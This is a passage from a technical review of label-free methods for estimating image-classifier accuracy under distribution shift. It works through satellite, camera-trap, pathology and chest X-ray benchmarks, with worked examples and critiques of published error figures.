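For large sets and a 5% significance level, the filter returns SUITABLE if $t$ is above about 1.645 and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise. Suppose $p_c$ averages 61% on 900 source images and 58% on 900 user images, with a standard deviation of 25 points in both sets, and the user tolerates a loss of 5 points. Then $t = 2/1.18 \approx 1.70$, and the filter returns SUITABLE. If the user average were 57.5%, $t$ would be 1.27 and the filter would return INCONCLUSIVE, even though the estimated loss of 3.5 points is within the margin. An INCONCLUSIVE result can therefore mean that the model has become worse or that there are too few images to tell.

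### The guarantee and its condition

If the values of $p_c$ are independent and normally distributed, the test rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, the significance level. This is a statement about estimated probabilities, and the user cares about accuracy. To connect them, Pouget and colleagues define the calibration errors $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$ as the expected $p_c$ minus the accuracy on source and target. Accuracy has fallen by more than $m$ exactly when

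$$\mu_T < \mu_S - m', \qquad m' = m + \delta_S - \delta_T.$$

Running the test with $m'$ in place of $m$ therefore limits the chance of a wrong approval to $\alpha$. If $p_c$ is right on the source but 4 points too high on the user's data, a margin of 5 points must shrink to 1 point.

The user can't compute this correction without labels. The average of $p_c$ on the target is observable, so anyone who knew $\delta_T$ could subtract it from that average to get the accuracy without a test.

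Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the calibration errors are unknown or are not much smaller than 1. Requiring errors much smaller than 1 is too lenient for practical margins. An error of 4 points (0.04) meets that requirement, but if $p_c$ is 4 points too high on the user's images in the example above, the true accuracy is 54%, which is 7 points below the source, and the filter still returns SUITABLE. More unlabelled data would only make the wrong approval more certain, since having ten times as many images in both sets would raise $t$ from 1.7 to 5.4.

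They suggest that the model's owner periodically collect a small labelled sample from a potential user, measure both calibration errors, and adjust the margin. This is sensible, but it makes the method depend on local labels. In their experiments they left the correction out and used $m' = m$, because such a sample may be unavailable or unrepresentative. Their results therefore show how often the filter is right without any guarantee that it will be.

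### How the folds differ

The experiments use three DenseNet121 networks, trained with different random seeds on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. The shifted images come from two later periods. Pouget and colleagues divided them by year, by region within each period, and by region and year together for Europe, Asia and the Americas. They wanted each fold to have enough images for the test, and the smallest has 666. The table gives the true accuracy for each region, averaged over the three networks.

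| Region | 2013–2015 | 2016–2017 | Lowest and highest single year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 50.7% | 33.5% | not divided by year |
| Americas | 58.0% | 56.2% | 52.9% (2017), 61.1% (2013) |
| Asia | 56.3% | 55.7% | 53.6% (2016), 59.5% (2017) |
| Europe | 63.3% | 56.4% | 46.6% (2017), 68.1% (2014) |
| Oceania | 66.4% | 59.6% | not divided by year |

Average accuracy on held-out source images is 61.3%. Accuracy is far lower for Africa in the later period, but it is also almost 15 points lower for Europe in 2017. Accuracy differs more between Europe's best and worst years than between any two regions outside Africa, so even a fold for one region can combine quite different cases.

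*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also finds that Africa is generally the worst region, and notes that it has the second-fewest training images. Scarcity can't fully explain this, because Oceania has the fewest images and the highest accuracy in both periods. Koh and colleagues found large differences between regions only when the period changed as well. When they trained a model on a mixture that included the later years, accuracy varied much less across regions. Multicalibration across regions using only source data would therefore have given little warning, since Africa did well in the training years.

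Koh and colleagues suggest that label shift explains part of the African result. Africa's labels include far fewer recreational facilities and many more single residential units than those of the other regions. Pouget and colleagues designed their filter for covariate shift and say that it doesn't address label shift, so Africa, where a warning matters most, may fall partly outside the filter's intended use.

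### What the filter got right

The main experiments use a 5% significance level and a margin of zero, so SUITABLE is correct only if accuracy on the user's fold is at least as high as on the source test data. On the shifted folds, 91.9% of the filter's decisions were correct. It returned SUITABLE in 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen (the false positive rate). Across source and shifted folds together, Pouget and colleagues report that the filter never returned SUITABLE when accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points. It returned SUITABLE over 80% of the time when accuracy was more than 3 points higher than on the source test data, and always when it was more than 6 points higher.

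The 91.9% should be compared with the almost 75% that a filter would have scored by always returning INCONCLUSIVE, since unsuitable cases outnumbered suitable ones by nearly three to one among the shifted folds. Together with the false positive rate, these figures imply that the real filter withheld approval in roughly a quarter of the suitable cases. That is a reasonable tradeoff for rarely approving a bad model, but a user in a suitable region would fairly often get no useful answer.

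Pouget and colleagues describe nearly 29,000 experiments, which sounds like far more evidence about places than it is. There are 46 folds, 16 from the source years and 30 shifted. Each serves as the user's data 210 times, with different pairs of source subsets for fitting and testing, and the whole procedure runs on three networks:

$$46 \times 210 \times 3 = 28{,}980.$$

All 630 experiments for Africa in 2016–2017 use the same African images. The folds also share images, so a European image from 2014 appears in the folds for 2014, Europe in 2013–2015 and Europe in 2014. At most 19 of the 30 shifted folds can be chosen without any two sharing an image, and two of those 19 are African. The published confidence intervals come from the three training runs, so they measure how much the result varies between networks, not how well the filter would work in a new country.

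Pouget and colleagues may also have left the largest drops out of their count. They count about 8,400 experiments with a drop of more than 3 points, but their list of accuracies has 18 shifted folds more than 3 points below the source average, and those folds alone should give about 11,000 experiments. The most likely reason for the gap is that the count covers only the range in their chart, which stops at a drop of 7 points. That would exclude Africa in 2016–2017, where the drop was almost 28 points. A wrong approval there is unlikely, because the wrong decisions they plot lie close to the boundary between suitable and unsuitable.

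The decisions aren't broken down by region, so we can only infer where the mistakes are. If they cluster near the boundary, they should be most common in folds whose accuracy is close to the source's, where a mistake also does the least harm. These folds include Europe in 2013 (61.3%) and the Americas in 2013 and 2014 (61.1% and 60.9%).

On RxRx1, the filter was right in 97.5% of shifted cases. Pouget and colleagues attribute this high score to the wide spread in accuracy across folds, from 2% to 50%.

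### Why a margin of zero is an easy test

In the appendix, Pouget and colleagues compare the average $p_c$ with the true accuracy. On source test data, the errors are centred on zero. On the shifted folds, the average $p_c$ is often too high, with errors on a scale that runs up to 15 points, and the overestimate tends to grow as accuracy falls. The filter still makes good decisions because accuracy falls faster than the overestimate grows, so the estimated drop is too small but usually has the right sign.

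When the margin $m$ is zero, only the sign of the estimated drop matters. Suppose $p_c$ overestimates accuracy by 0.4 points for every point of accuracy lost, so that a real drop of $d$ points looks like a drop of $0.6d$. With plenty of images and a margin of zero, the filter still withholds approval after any real drop. With a margin of 5 points, it approves the model whenever $0.6d$ is below 5, which allows real drops of up to 8.3 points. Most users can tolerate a small loss, so they get less protection than the main results suggest.

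In a small experiment with a margin of 5 points, Pouget and colleagues fitted the filter on European source images and applied it to shifted folds, with and without recalibrating $p_c$ on the user's labels. The false positive rate was higher without those labels. Estimated and true accuracy remained highly correlated, and they conclude that a suitable margin can reduce the risk. However, the choice of margin depends on the size of the overestimate, which varies from fold to fold.

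Combining the signals brought little benefit under shift. Energy alone also gave 91.9% correct decisions on the shifted folds, with a lower false positive rate of 0.008, and so did the largest raw score. Maximum confidence alone gave 88.4%. The standard deviation of the raw scores gave 72.3% correct decisions on the source folds, so a developer who tested it only on source data might have thought it mediocre but usable. On the shifted folds, it gave 28.3% correct decisions and led to approval in 81% of the cases in which accuracy had fallen.

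### Estimates for a particular region

No study appears to publish a label-free accuracy estimate for each FMoW region next to the true accuracy. Garg and colleagues come closest, with an average error of about 2.7 points for ATC across twelve FMoW sets, ten of which are single regions. Judging by the accuracies that Pouget and colleagues report for the same kind of network, guessing 56% for every set would give an average error of 4.8 points, so ATC seems to detect real differences in accuracy between the sets. But twelve errors averaging 2.7 points add up to about 32 points, so the average doesn't rule out a 20-point error in Africa. Baek and colleagues report ALine-D's error only for one pooled set.

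In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) predict how well a model will transfer from one country to another. They use *optimal transport*, which matches the images of one country to those of another so that the total distance between matched images is as small as possible. This distance can reflect how different the images look, how far apart they were taken, or both. They trained a model in each of 25 countries in FMoW and measured its relative loss of accuracy in the others, compared with a model trained in the target country.

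The best distance on FMoW used only coordinates. GeoCLIP, an encoder pretrained on geotagged photographs, turned each latitude and longitude into a description of the place. Distances between these descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the loss of accuracy and explained 41% of its variation, compared with 0.46 and 14% for distances based on the images themselves, and 0.24 and 9% for plain geographic distance. Such a distance is useful for ranking countries before buying any images, but it can't be converted into an accuracy, because the loss is relative to a locally trained model, and measuring that model's accuracy takes local labels. Zhang and colleagues also ignore the year. A distance based on coordinates is the same for a place in 2014 and in 2017, but the accuracy of Pouget and colleagues' networks in Europe differed by 21 points between those years.

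Some other methods address related questions. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) searches FMoW validation data from the training years for subgroups where a model performs poorly. Its diagnostic uses no target images, so it can warn that a model is fragile but can't estimate accuracy for a named region. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to raise an alert when performance deteriorates. Like the filter, it gives a decision but no accuracy figure.

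*On the Transferability of Learning Models for Semantic Segmentation for Remote Sensing Data* (2023) uses spectral indices to produce stand-in labels for models that assign a land-cover class to each part of an image. These indices are simple formulas that identify crops, forests or water from the light reflected at different wavelengths, and they work fairly well in many parts of the world. They would not help much with FMoW, where the images have only red, green and blue channels and the model must distinguish 62 kinds of building and land use.

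The data for a proper regional test already exist. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) adds 173,208 unlabelled images to the 22,108 labelled ones from the latest period, which covers two years and five regions. Researchers could compute AC, DoC, ATC and ALine estimates for each of the ten year-region combinations and use the labelled images to measure each estimate's signed error.

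## Camera traps, where each site sees different species

A camera trap is an automatic camera left in the wild to photograph passing animals. It photographs the same background repeatedly, so a model can learn to link that background with the animals that usually walk past it. The link is useless at a new camera. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes such models as learning "the cameras as much as the animals". *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites an early demonstration by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, who found that testing on held-out images from the training cameras substantially overstates accuracy at new locations.

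Cropping images to the animal shows roughly how much of the accuracy lost at new sites comes from the background. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024), a classifier trained on whole images did roughly 30% worse at unseen locations, and one trained on cropped images did around 15% worse. Some of the remaining loss may come from differences in lighting and vegetation. *Scout* (2026) notes that these also change over time at a single camera.

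Cropping also doesn't correct for differences in the mix of species. A camera on a riverbank photographs birds and semi-aquatic animals that rarely appear in the forest interior. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), a classifier for African tropical forests, reaches 89% accuracy in the forest interior, 86% at a park edge and 72% on riverbanks. Its predecessor had 35 classes instead of 64 and scored about the same in the forest and on the riverbanks, but only 62% at the park edge, probably because its classes didn't include some of the animals there. The share of empty frames also varies between sites. A new camera therefore usually brings both label shift and a change in the images.

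### Errors on the pooled cameras

Baek and colleagues tested label-free estimates for 157 networks on iWildCam, with the unseen cameras pooled into one target set. Neither the accuracies ($R^2$ = 0.738, slope 0.700) nor the agreements ($R^2$ = 0.424, slope 0.411) lay close to a line. For a model with 75% source accuracy, the accuracy line gives 66.8% on the new cameras and the agreement line gives 57.3%. The agreement line is too pessimistic here for any model with a source accuracy above about 42%, whereas it tended to be slightly too optimistic on the shifts with strong lines.

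| Estimate | MAE on the pooled cameras, in points |
|---|---|
| AC | 4.46 |
| ALine-D | 4.95 |
| DoC, direct | 5.02 |
| ALine-S | 6.01 |
| Plain agreement | 7.35 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 12.12 |

The low $R^2$ for agreement correctly indicates that ALine is unreliable here, with errors three to four times as large as on FMoW. ATC would have been a poor fallback, although it beat ALine-D on most of the weak-line shifts in the experiments with foundation models.

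Baek and colleagues write that ALine-D beats the other methods even when the linear relationship fails, but in their table AC is half a point better on iWildCam. This is weak evidence for AC, because they needed target labels to choose between its results with and without temperature scaling.

Without a constant guess for comparison, it is also unclear whether an error of about 5 points is good.

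### Why ATC may have done worst

ATC is the most refined of the three confidence methods, and it did well on FMoW. Baek and colleagues don't explain the 12.12 figure, so the explanation that follows is conjecture.

One possible reason is that many of the models are weak. ATC's estimates were also worst for weak models on other shifts. Of the 157 iWildCam models, 95 come from four small or old network families (AlexNet, ShuffleNet, MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet), compared with 40 of the 161 FMoW models. But Baek and colleagues don't report how accurate these networks are on iWildCam.

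The species mix may matter as well. Suppose a model only has to tell frames with animals from empty ones. It is right on 90% of animal frames and 80% of empty ones, and half the source frames contain an animal, so its source accuracy is 85%. Its confidence is 0.6 on the quarter of animal frames where the animal is partly hidden and on 5% of empty frames, and 0.9 on all the others. So 15% of source frames have confidence 0.6, which matches the error rate, and ATC's threshold therefore lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

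At a new camera, only 10% of frames contain an animal, and nothing else has changed. Accuracy falls to 81% because the model is worse on empty frames. But only 7% of frames now have low confidence, so ATC estimates 93%, while AC gives 87.9% and DoC 87.4%. All three estimates rise although accuracy falls, and ATC's rises most because a frame that crosses its threshold counts fully. This sensitivity helps when accuracy falls faster than confidence, as it did on ImageNet, but it could make the estimate worse at a camera where confidence changes mainly because the animals are different. The published MAE can't confirm this, because it doesn't show whether ATC's estimates on iWildCam were too high or too low.

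### Estimating the class shares first

If label shift is the problem, one can try to estimate how common each class is in the new site's unlabelled data, a step called *quantification*, and then work out the accuracy from those estimates.

Counting the model's predictions is not enough. At the camera above, the model reports an animal in 27% of frames, although the true share is 10%, because it also reports one in a fifth of the empty frames. *Adjusted classify and count* corrects for this with the error rates measured on the source. If a share $q$ of the frames contain an animal, then

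$$0.9\,q + 0.2\,(1-q) = 0.27, \qquad q = \frac{0.27-0.2}{0.9-0.2} = 0.1.$$

The same step produced the disease rate in the hospital example. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that it works because label shift does not change the images within each class, so the source error rates still apply.

The *confusion matrix* shows how often the model gives each answer for each true class. Combining its source rates with the new $q$ fills in the matrix for the camera:

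| | Source, 50% animals | Camera, 10% animals |
|---|---|---|
| Animal, reported as animal | 45% | 9% |
| Animal, reported as empty | 5% | 1% |
| Empty, reported as animal | 10% | 18% |
| Empty, reported as empty | 40% | 72% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 81% |

In general, if the model is right on a share $\text{tpr}$ of the animal frames and $\text{tnr}$ of the empty ones, its accuracy is

$$\text{tpr}\cdot q + \text{tnr}\cdot(1-q).$$

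Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) use this formula in *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* to show that accuracy under label shift equals source accuracy only if the two rates are equal.

The correction is unstable when the model barely separates the classes. If the model reported an animal in 30% of animal frames and 20% of empty ones, the denominator would be 0.1, and a 1-point error in the share of frames reported to contain an animal would become a 10-point error in $q$. Newer quantifiers use more of the model's output. For each class, KDEy fits a smooth curve to the probabilities the model gives that class's source examples, then finds the mixture of these curves that best matches the probabilities on the target.

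*LEAP* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the accuracy calculation to any number of classes. With $n$ classes, the matrix has $n^2$ unknown cells, and the method finds them by solving linear equations. Some of these equations follow from the label-shift assumption, and a quantifier such as KDEy supplies the class shares. There are more than $n^2$ valid equations, so each version of LEAP selects $n^2$ of them. The completed matrix also gives measures other than accuracy, such as the share of leopards that the model finds. For iWildCam's 182 classes, however, the matrix would have 33,124 cells, and a rare species may have too few source images to measure the model's error rates on it.

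### When the background changes too

Now suppose that the new camera also faces tall grass, which raises the model's false alarm rate on empty frames from 20% to 30%. The model detects an animal in 36% of frames. Adjusted classify and count treats the extra false alarms as real animals and estimates that 22.9% of frames contain an animal. This raises its accuracy estimate slightly, from 81% to 82.3%, although the grass has lowered the true accuracy from 81% to 72%.

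The formula returns an accuracy between 80% and 90% for every value of $q$, so no value could have given the right answer. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents the lower limit as a guarantee that, under label shift, accuracy can't fall below the source accuracy on the model's worst class. The guarantee doesn't hold at this camera, where accuracy is 8 points below that limit.

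*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) suggests repeating the correction with other classifiers as a partial check. Under pure label shift they should all give the same class shares, so clearly different results suggest that the assumption is wrong. Suppose a second model finds 80% of animals and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, which the grass doesn't affect. It flags an animal in 17% of frames and gives $q = 10\%$, far from the first model's 22.9%. But like agreement-based estimates, the check misses errors that the models share. If the grass raised the second model's false-alarm rate to 20%, that model would also give 22.9%.

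Volpi and colleagues' follow-up to LEAP, *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift* (2026), adds a measure of uncertainty to the estimate, which is useful at a camera with few images. Their algorithms still assume label shift, so a narrow interval wouldn't rule out an error like the one caused by the grass.

### LEAP, DoC and ATC under each kind of shift

Moreo compared the three methods under simulated covariate shift and simulated label shift. The naive baseline assumes that source accuracy stays the same.

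For covariate shift, he trained three language models on one collection of film or business reviews and tested them on sets that contained more and more reviews from another collection. Every collection had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. For label shift, he used ten tabular datasets and four kinds of classifier, and drew test sets in which the share of positive examples could be anything from 0 to 100%. Each test set had 250 examples. Averaging his results over all datasets and models gives these errors, in points:

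| Type of shift | Naive | ATC | DoC, fitted | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Label shift, all classifiers | 11.3 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Label shift, neural network only | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

LEAP is the best method under label shift, but under covariate shift it is hardly better than the naive baseline, and Moreo found that the difference was not significant. DoC does well under both kinds of shift, though under label shift it was helped by source samples with varied class shares.

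ATC's weak result under label shift fits the conjecture about iWildCam, but part of it comes from the nearest-neighbour classifiers, for which ATC's average error was 12.9 points. These classifiers could output only eleven different probabilities, too few for ATC's threshold to work well.

LEAP can also fail badly when its assumption holds. For one simple classifier on a yeast protein dataset, KDEy's estimate of the class share was off by 33.6 points on average, and LEAP's accuracy estimate was off by 32.5, compared with 27.3 for the naive baseline.

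Moreo found that the quantifiers that did best under one type of shift were often among the worst under the other, and he concludes that users need to be fairly sure which type they face. At a new camera, they usually face both. His experiments tested each type separately, on text and tabular data with only two classes, so they don't show which method would do best on iWildCam.

### From the pool to one camera

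Pooling cameras makes label shift look milder than it is at any one of them. Suppose the earlier animal-or-empty model, without the grass, runs on two cameras with equal numbers of frames. Animals appear in 10% of the first camera's frames and 90% of the second's. The pooled rate is 50%, as in the source, so the pooled accuracy is 85% and the naive estimate is exactly right. But the accuracy is 81% at the first camera and 89% at the second. The test cameras in iWildCam are unlikely to balance this exactly, but their combined species mix is probably much closer to the source than a typical single camera's is. A method that is inaccurate under label shift could therefore look better on the pooled cameras than it would in use.

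Chance errors at a single camera are also larger than they would be for the same number of independent images, because a camera often takes several nearly identical frames of the same animal. The median iWildCam camera has about 200 images. The earlier figure of about 3 points was the average error of an unbiased ATC estimate on 200 independent images. If the images came in bursts of five and the model did equally well or badly on every frame in a burst, there would be only about 40 independent cases, and the average error would be about 7 points.

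*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) deals with this dependence by resampling whole cameras when it calculates confidence intervals, or whole image sequences where the data don't identify the camera. It tests its models on labelled images from three collections that weren't used in training. The test uses at most 1,000 images per class from each collection, which makes common species rarer than they are in the field, so even this test doesn't show the accuracy a user would get at one camera.

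Baek and colleagues don't break their errors down by camera either. The better methods had an error of about 5 points on a large group of cameras pooled together, but the error at a single camera could be much larger.

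## Tumour slides from one unseen hospital

The Camelyon17 test set comes from a single hospital, so any estimation error published for it is an error at one site, unlike the errors on the pooled cameras.

### The slides and the hospitals

In this task, a model receives a patch of 96 by 96 pixels and predicts whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. Pathologists outlined the tumours on 50 slides, ten from each of five hospitals, and Koh and colleagues cut about 450,000 patches from them. The fifth hospital supplies 85,054 test patches, but these are far from independent, because they come from only ten slides and neighbouring patches can share two-thirds of their area.

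The hospitals differ in their scanners and in how they stain their slides. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), three of the five hospitals used the same scanner and the other two each used a different one.

Accuracy might also drop because the fifth hospital's slides are harder to read. To test this, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data and measured accuracy on the other nine. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that the shift between hospitals causes much of the drop.

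### Errors at the fifth hospital

Baek and colleagues estimated the accuracy of at least 150 networks at this hospital. The table gives the MAE in points.

| Estimate | MAE at the fifth hospital |
|---|---|
| ALine-D | 5.47 |
| Plain agreement | 6.79 |
| ALine-S | 8.31 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 11.93 |
| AC | 13.30 |
| DoC, direct | 13.57 |

DoC does slightly worse than AC, so subtracting the overconfidence measured at the source hospitals didn't help. The figures for AC and DoC also somewhat overstate how well these methods do, because each figure is again the better of the results before and after temperature scaling. Picking the better result can't help ATC in a two-class task.

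Half of the patches contain tumour, so a coin toss would score 50%. If the networks' accuracies were spread evenly between 50% and 95%, guessing 72.5% for every network would give an average error of 11.25 points. ATC, AC and DoC would all do worse than this guess, and ALine-D's error would be about half that of the guess.

These errors are averages over many networks at a single hospital, so they show that ATC, AC and DoC can fail badly at a real site, but not how often. At another hospital, ALine-D's average error might be 2 points or 15. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for its distinctive patches, so it may be harder than a typical new site. They also warn that testing at a single outside hospital may not be enough.

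The average also doesn't give the error for any particular network. An MAE of 5.47 could mean that half the networks had almost no error and the other half were off by about 11 points.

Researchers could hold out each of the five hospitals in turn. This would give five site errors for each estimator from the same data, although each error would still depend on only ten slides.

### Why equally accurate models come apart

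*Accuracy on the Line* reports that networks with 95% source accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the fifth hospital. A method that relies mainly on source accuracy is unlikely to distinguish between these networks.

Chance in training explains part of the spread. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the fifth hospital and 3.1 points at the fourth. The fourth hospital's figure is lower partly because they stopped each training run when accuracy at that hospital was highest.

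Suppose, for example, that one network recognises tumours by the shape of cell nuclei and another by their darkness. Both cues may work equally well at the source hospitals, and the random seed may influence which one a network learns. If the new hospital's stain is darker throughout, the second network may label almost every patch as tumour. It would then be right about half the time, but could still be very confident.

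Random seeds don't fully explain the spread, which remained when *Accuracy on the Line* averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't make source accuracy a better guide. Strong data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, reduced the spread considerably but didn't remove it.

The similarity of the patches may also contribute. In a simulation with CIFAR-10 photographs, the same researchers built a set from many altered copies of a few images. Building the test set this way increased the variation in target accuracy much more than building the training set this way. With only ten slides, one unusual slide can change overall accuracy a lot. If it supplies a tenth of the patches, a network that scores 90% on the other slides and 50% on this one scores 86% overall.

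### A warning without a replacement

At the fifth hospital, the $R^2$ is 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement. Both are low, so a user who checked the agreements before applying ALine would have been right to distrust it.

The two fitted lines are nonetheless very similar. Agreement has a slope of 0.381 and a bias of 0.075, compared with 0.373 and 0.046 for accuracy. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line gives 75.9% and the accuracy line gives 74.5%. The problem here is that the networks lie far from both lines, whereas at the wildlife cameras the agreement line was a poor substitute for the accuracy line. Even a line fitted with the hospital's own labels would give 74.5% for every network with 95% source accuracy, including those that score 50% or 95% at the hospital.

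ALine-D also uses how often each network agrees with the others at the hospital, which probably explains why its error is almost 3 points smaller than ALine-S's.

The check doesn't produce a better estimate. ATC's error here is more than twice ALine-D's, so it is a poor fallback, as it was at the wildlife cameras. For a network with 70% accuracy, labelling about 45 randomly chosen patches would give an average error as small as ALine-D's.

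### Adapting the model to the new hospital

One can also change the models so that the linear relationship holds, rather than look for a better estimator. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* using *test-time adaptation*, which updates a trained model on unlabelled target data while it is in use.

Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale each internal feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Normally the network keeps using the values it stored during training. Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 at the source hospitals, but a new stain changes these to 5 and 2. An average patch from the new hospital then gets a rescaled value of

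$$\frac{5-2}{1}=3,$$

which looks extreme to the rest of the network. With the new hospital's mean and standard deviation, the value is 0, as it would be for an average source patch.

The simplest form of adaptation replaces the stored values in this way. TENT and ETA, the two methods Kim and colleagues tested on Camelyon17, also adjust parameters in these layers to lower the entropy of the predictions, which pushes the predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1. After each update, Kim and colleagues ran the model on the current batch of target patches and on a batch of source patches to get the agreements and source accuracies that ALine needs.

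#### Why adaptation can restore the line

*Accuracy on the Line* contains a simple calculation that suggests an explanation. Suppose the two classes form bell-shaped clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right).$$

If a shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, it multiplies this fraction by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier. The probit-transformed accuracies therefore all lie on a line through the origin with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. A shift that moves the centres in a new direction lowers the accuracy of some classifiers more than others, so the points scatter.

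Kim and colleagues found that adaptation made a complicated shift look more like simple rescaling. They compared the directions of the class means on source and target data, using the features just before the network's final layer. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.69 without adaptation and 0.99 with TENT. They measured this on photographs with artificial noise, not on tumour slides, and the calculation covers accuracy but not agreement.

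#### Errors before and after

On Camelyon17, TENT raised the $R^2$ from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. The table gives the networks' average accuracy and the MAE of each estimate in points.

| | No adaptation | TENT | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 65.9% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| ALine-D | 13.46 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| ALine-S | 12.88 | 2.29 | 2.24 |
| ATC | 14.91 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
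| DoC, direct | 17.31 | 3.43 | 4.38 |
| AC | 21.69 | 6.94 | 6.85 |
| Plain agreement | 11.95 | 6.49 | 5.33 |

(In their text, Kim and colleagues describe the improvement as a fall from 12.88 to 1.42, but this compares ALine-S before adaptation with ALine-D after it. For ALine-D alone, the error fell from 13.46 to 1.42.)

Every estimate improved, including those that don't use a line. Adaptation also raised accuracy by almost 20 points, so it seems to have removed much of the shift that made estimation difficult.

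Without adaptation, ALine-D was off by 13.46 points here, compared with 5.47 in the experiments of Baek and colleagues at the same hospital. Plain agreement, not ALine-D, had the smallest error here. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues used a different set of networks, including some whose feature extractors they had left at random starting values. The average error at one hospital can therefore more than double, and the ranking of the methods can change, depending on which models the researchers include.

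#### When adaptation may not help

The benefit was much smaller on the pooled wildlife cameras. TENT raised accuracy there from 49.7% to 52.6%, and ALine-D's error rose from 2.82 to 2.96 points. On FMoW, where the linear trend was already strong, adaptation preserved it but didn't make the models more accurate.

Camelyon17 is also unusually favourable to adaptation because half the patches in both its source and target sets contain tumour. Suppose a feature averages 4 on tumour patches and 0 on normal ones, so its source mean is 2. At a hospital where 10% of patches contain tumour, the mean would be 0.4 even if the stain were identical. Batch normalisation would correct for this difference as if the colours had changed, which would shift the feature's normalised values on normal patches towards the source values for tumour. Koh and colleagues note that the classes in pathology data are typically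 very unbalanced, so this could easily happen in practice.

Poor settings can also make an adapted model much less accurate. When Kim and colleagues chose TENT's learning rate with an existing rule based on prediction entropy, the chosen model was 48 points less accurate at the fifth hospital than the best one. Such a rule may select a model that confidently gives every patch the same answer. Choosing by source accuracy gave a model within 1.4 points of the best for each setting they varied.

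### An estimate for a different model

The estimate after adaptation applies to the adapted model, not the one the developers validated. In the table above, the adapted networks classify about 85% of patches correctly, and the original networks 66%. A hospital that obtained an accurate estimate with TENT and then installed the original model would overestimate its accuracy by almost 20 percentage points.

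The adapted model changes with every batch, so the estimate averages accuracy over all the versions that processed the patches. A version that processes next month's slides may be better or worse.

The hospital also needs source data to measure source accuracy and agreement during adaptation. Privacy rules could make this difficult, but the amount needed may be small. On Camelyon17, ALine with 1% of the source data still had a smaller error than the other estimators. Vision transformers are a further obstacle because they generally use a different kind of normalisation, and an adaptation method designed for them strengthened the lines less consistently.

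### Recent work on pathology slides

A newer study, *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tests PathGen-CLIP, a model that connects pathology images with text, on Camelyon17. It uses the three hospitals that share a scanner as the reference and treats each of the other two as an unseen site. To detect a loss of performance, it combines signs of change in the images with signals from the model's output. Like the satellite filter, this detector gives a warning but does not estimate accuracy.

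*With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) studies how to classify whole slides of stomach tissue. A foundation model turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the system subtracts the hospital's average from these before classifying the slide. This requires no labels, only knowledge of which scanner produced the slide. But it carries the same risk as updating batch normalisation, because a hospital that receives more cancer cases could have a different average even if its stain and scanner were the same. The study also tests calibration, on which AC depends.

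## Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Most diseases are rarer among a hospital's patients than tumour is in Camelyon17's balanced set of patches. When a disease is rare, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model is useful. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 2,000 scans, or 5%, show a certain disease. A model that always answers "healthy" is right on 95% of the scans. Another model finds 80 of the 100 ill patients and wrongly flags 190 of the 1,900 healthy ones, so its accuracy is only 89.5%. Even with perfect accuracy estimates, a hospital that chose the more accurate model would get the one that finds none of the ill patients.

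The two models differ in *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients whom a model flags, which is zero for the first model and 80% for the second. The hospital also needs the *specificity*, the share of healthy patients whom the model doesn't flag (90% for the second model), and the *precision*, the share of flagged patients who are ill (80 out of 270, or about 30%, for the second model). All three measures can be calculated from the confusion matrix.

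### Calibrating flagged and unflagged scans separately

The hospital knows how many scans the model flagged. To fill in the whole confusion matrix, it needs only the precision and the *negative predictive value* (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who are healthy. If the model were calibrated on each of the two groups, its average confidence would equal the precision on the flagged scans and the NPV on the others.

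Calibration on all scans together doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 source scans, and 160 of the 200 patients are ill. Of the 800 unflagged patients, 760 are healthy. The model reports confidence 0.92 for every prediction, and 920 of the 1,000 predictions are right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But its precision is 80%, so it is 12 points overconfident when it flags a scan, and its NPV is 95%, so it is 3 points underconfident when it doesn't. These errors cancel because unflagged scans are four times as common as flagged ones.

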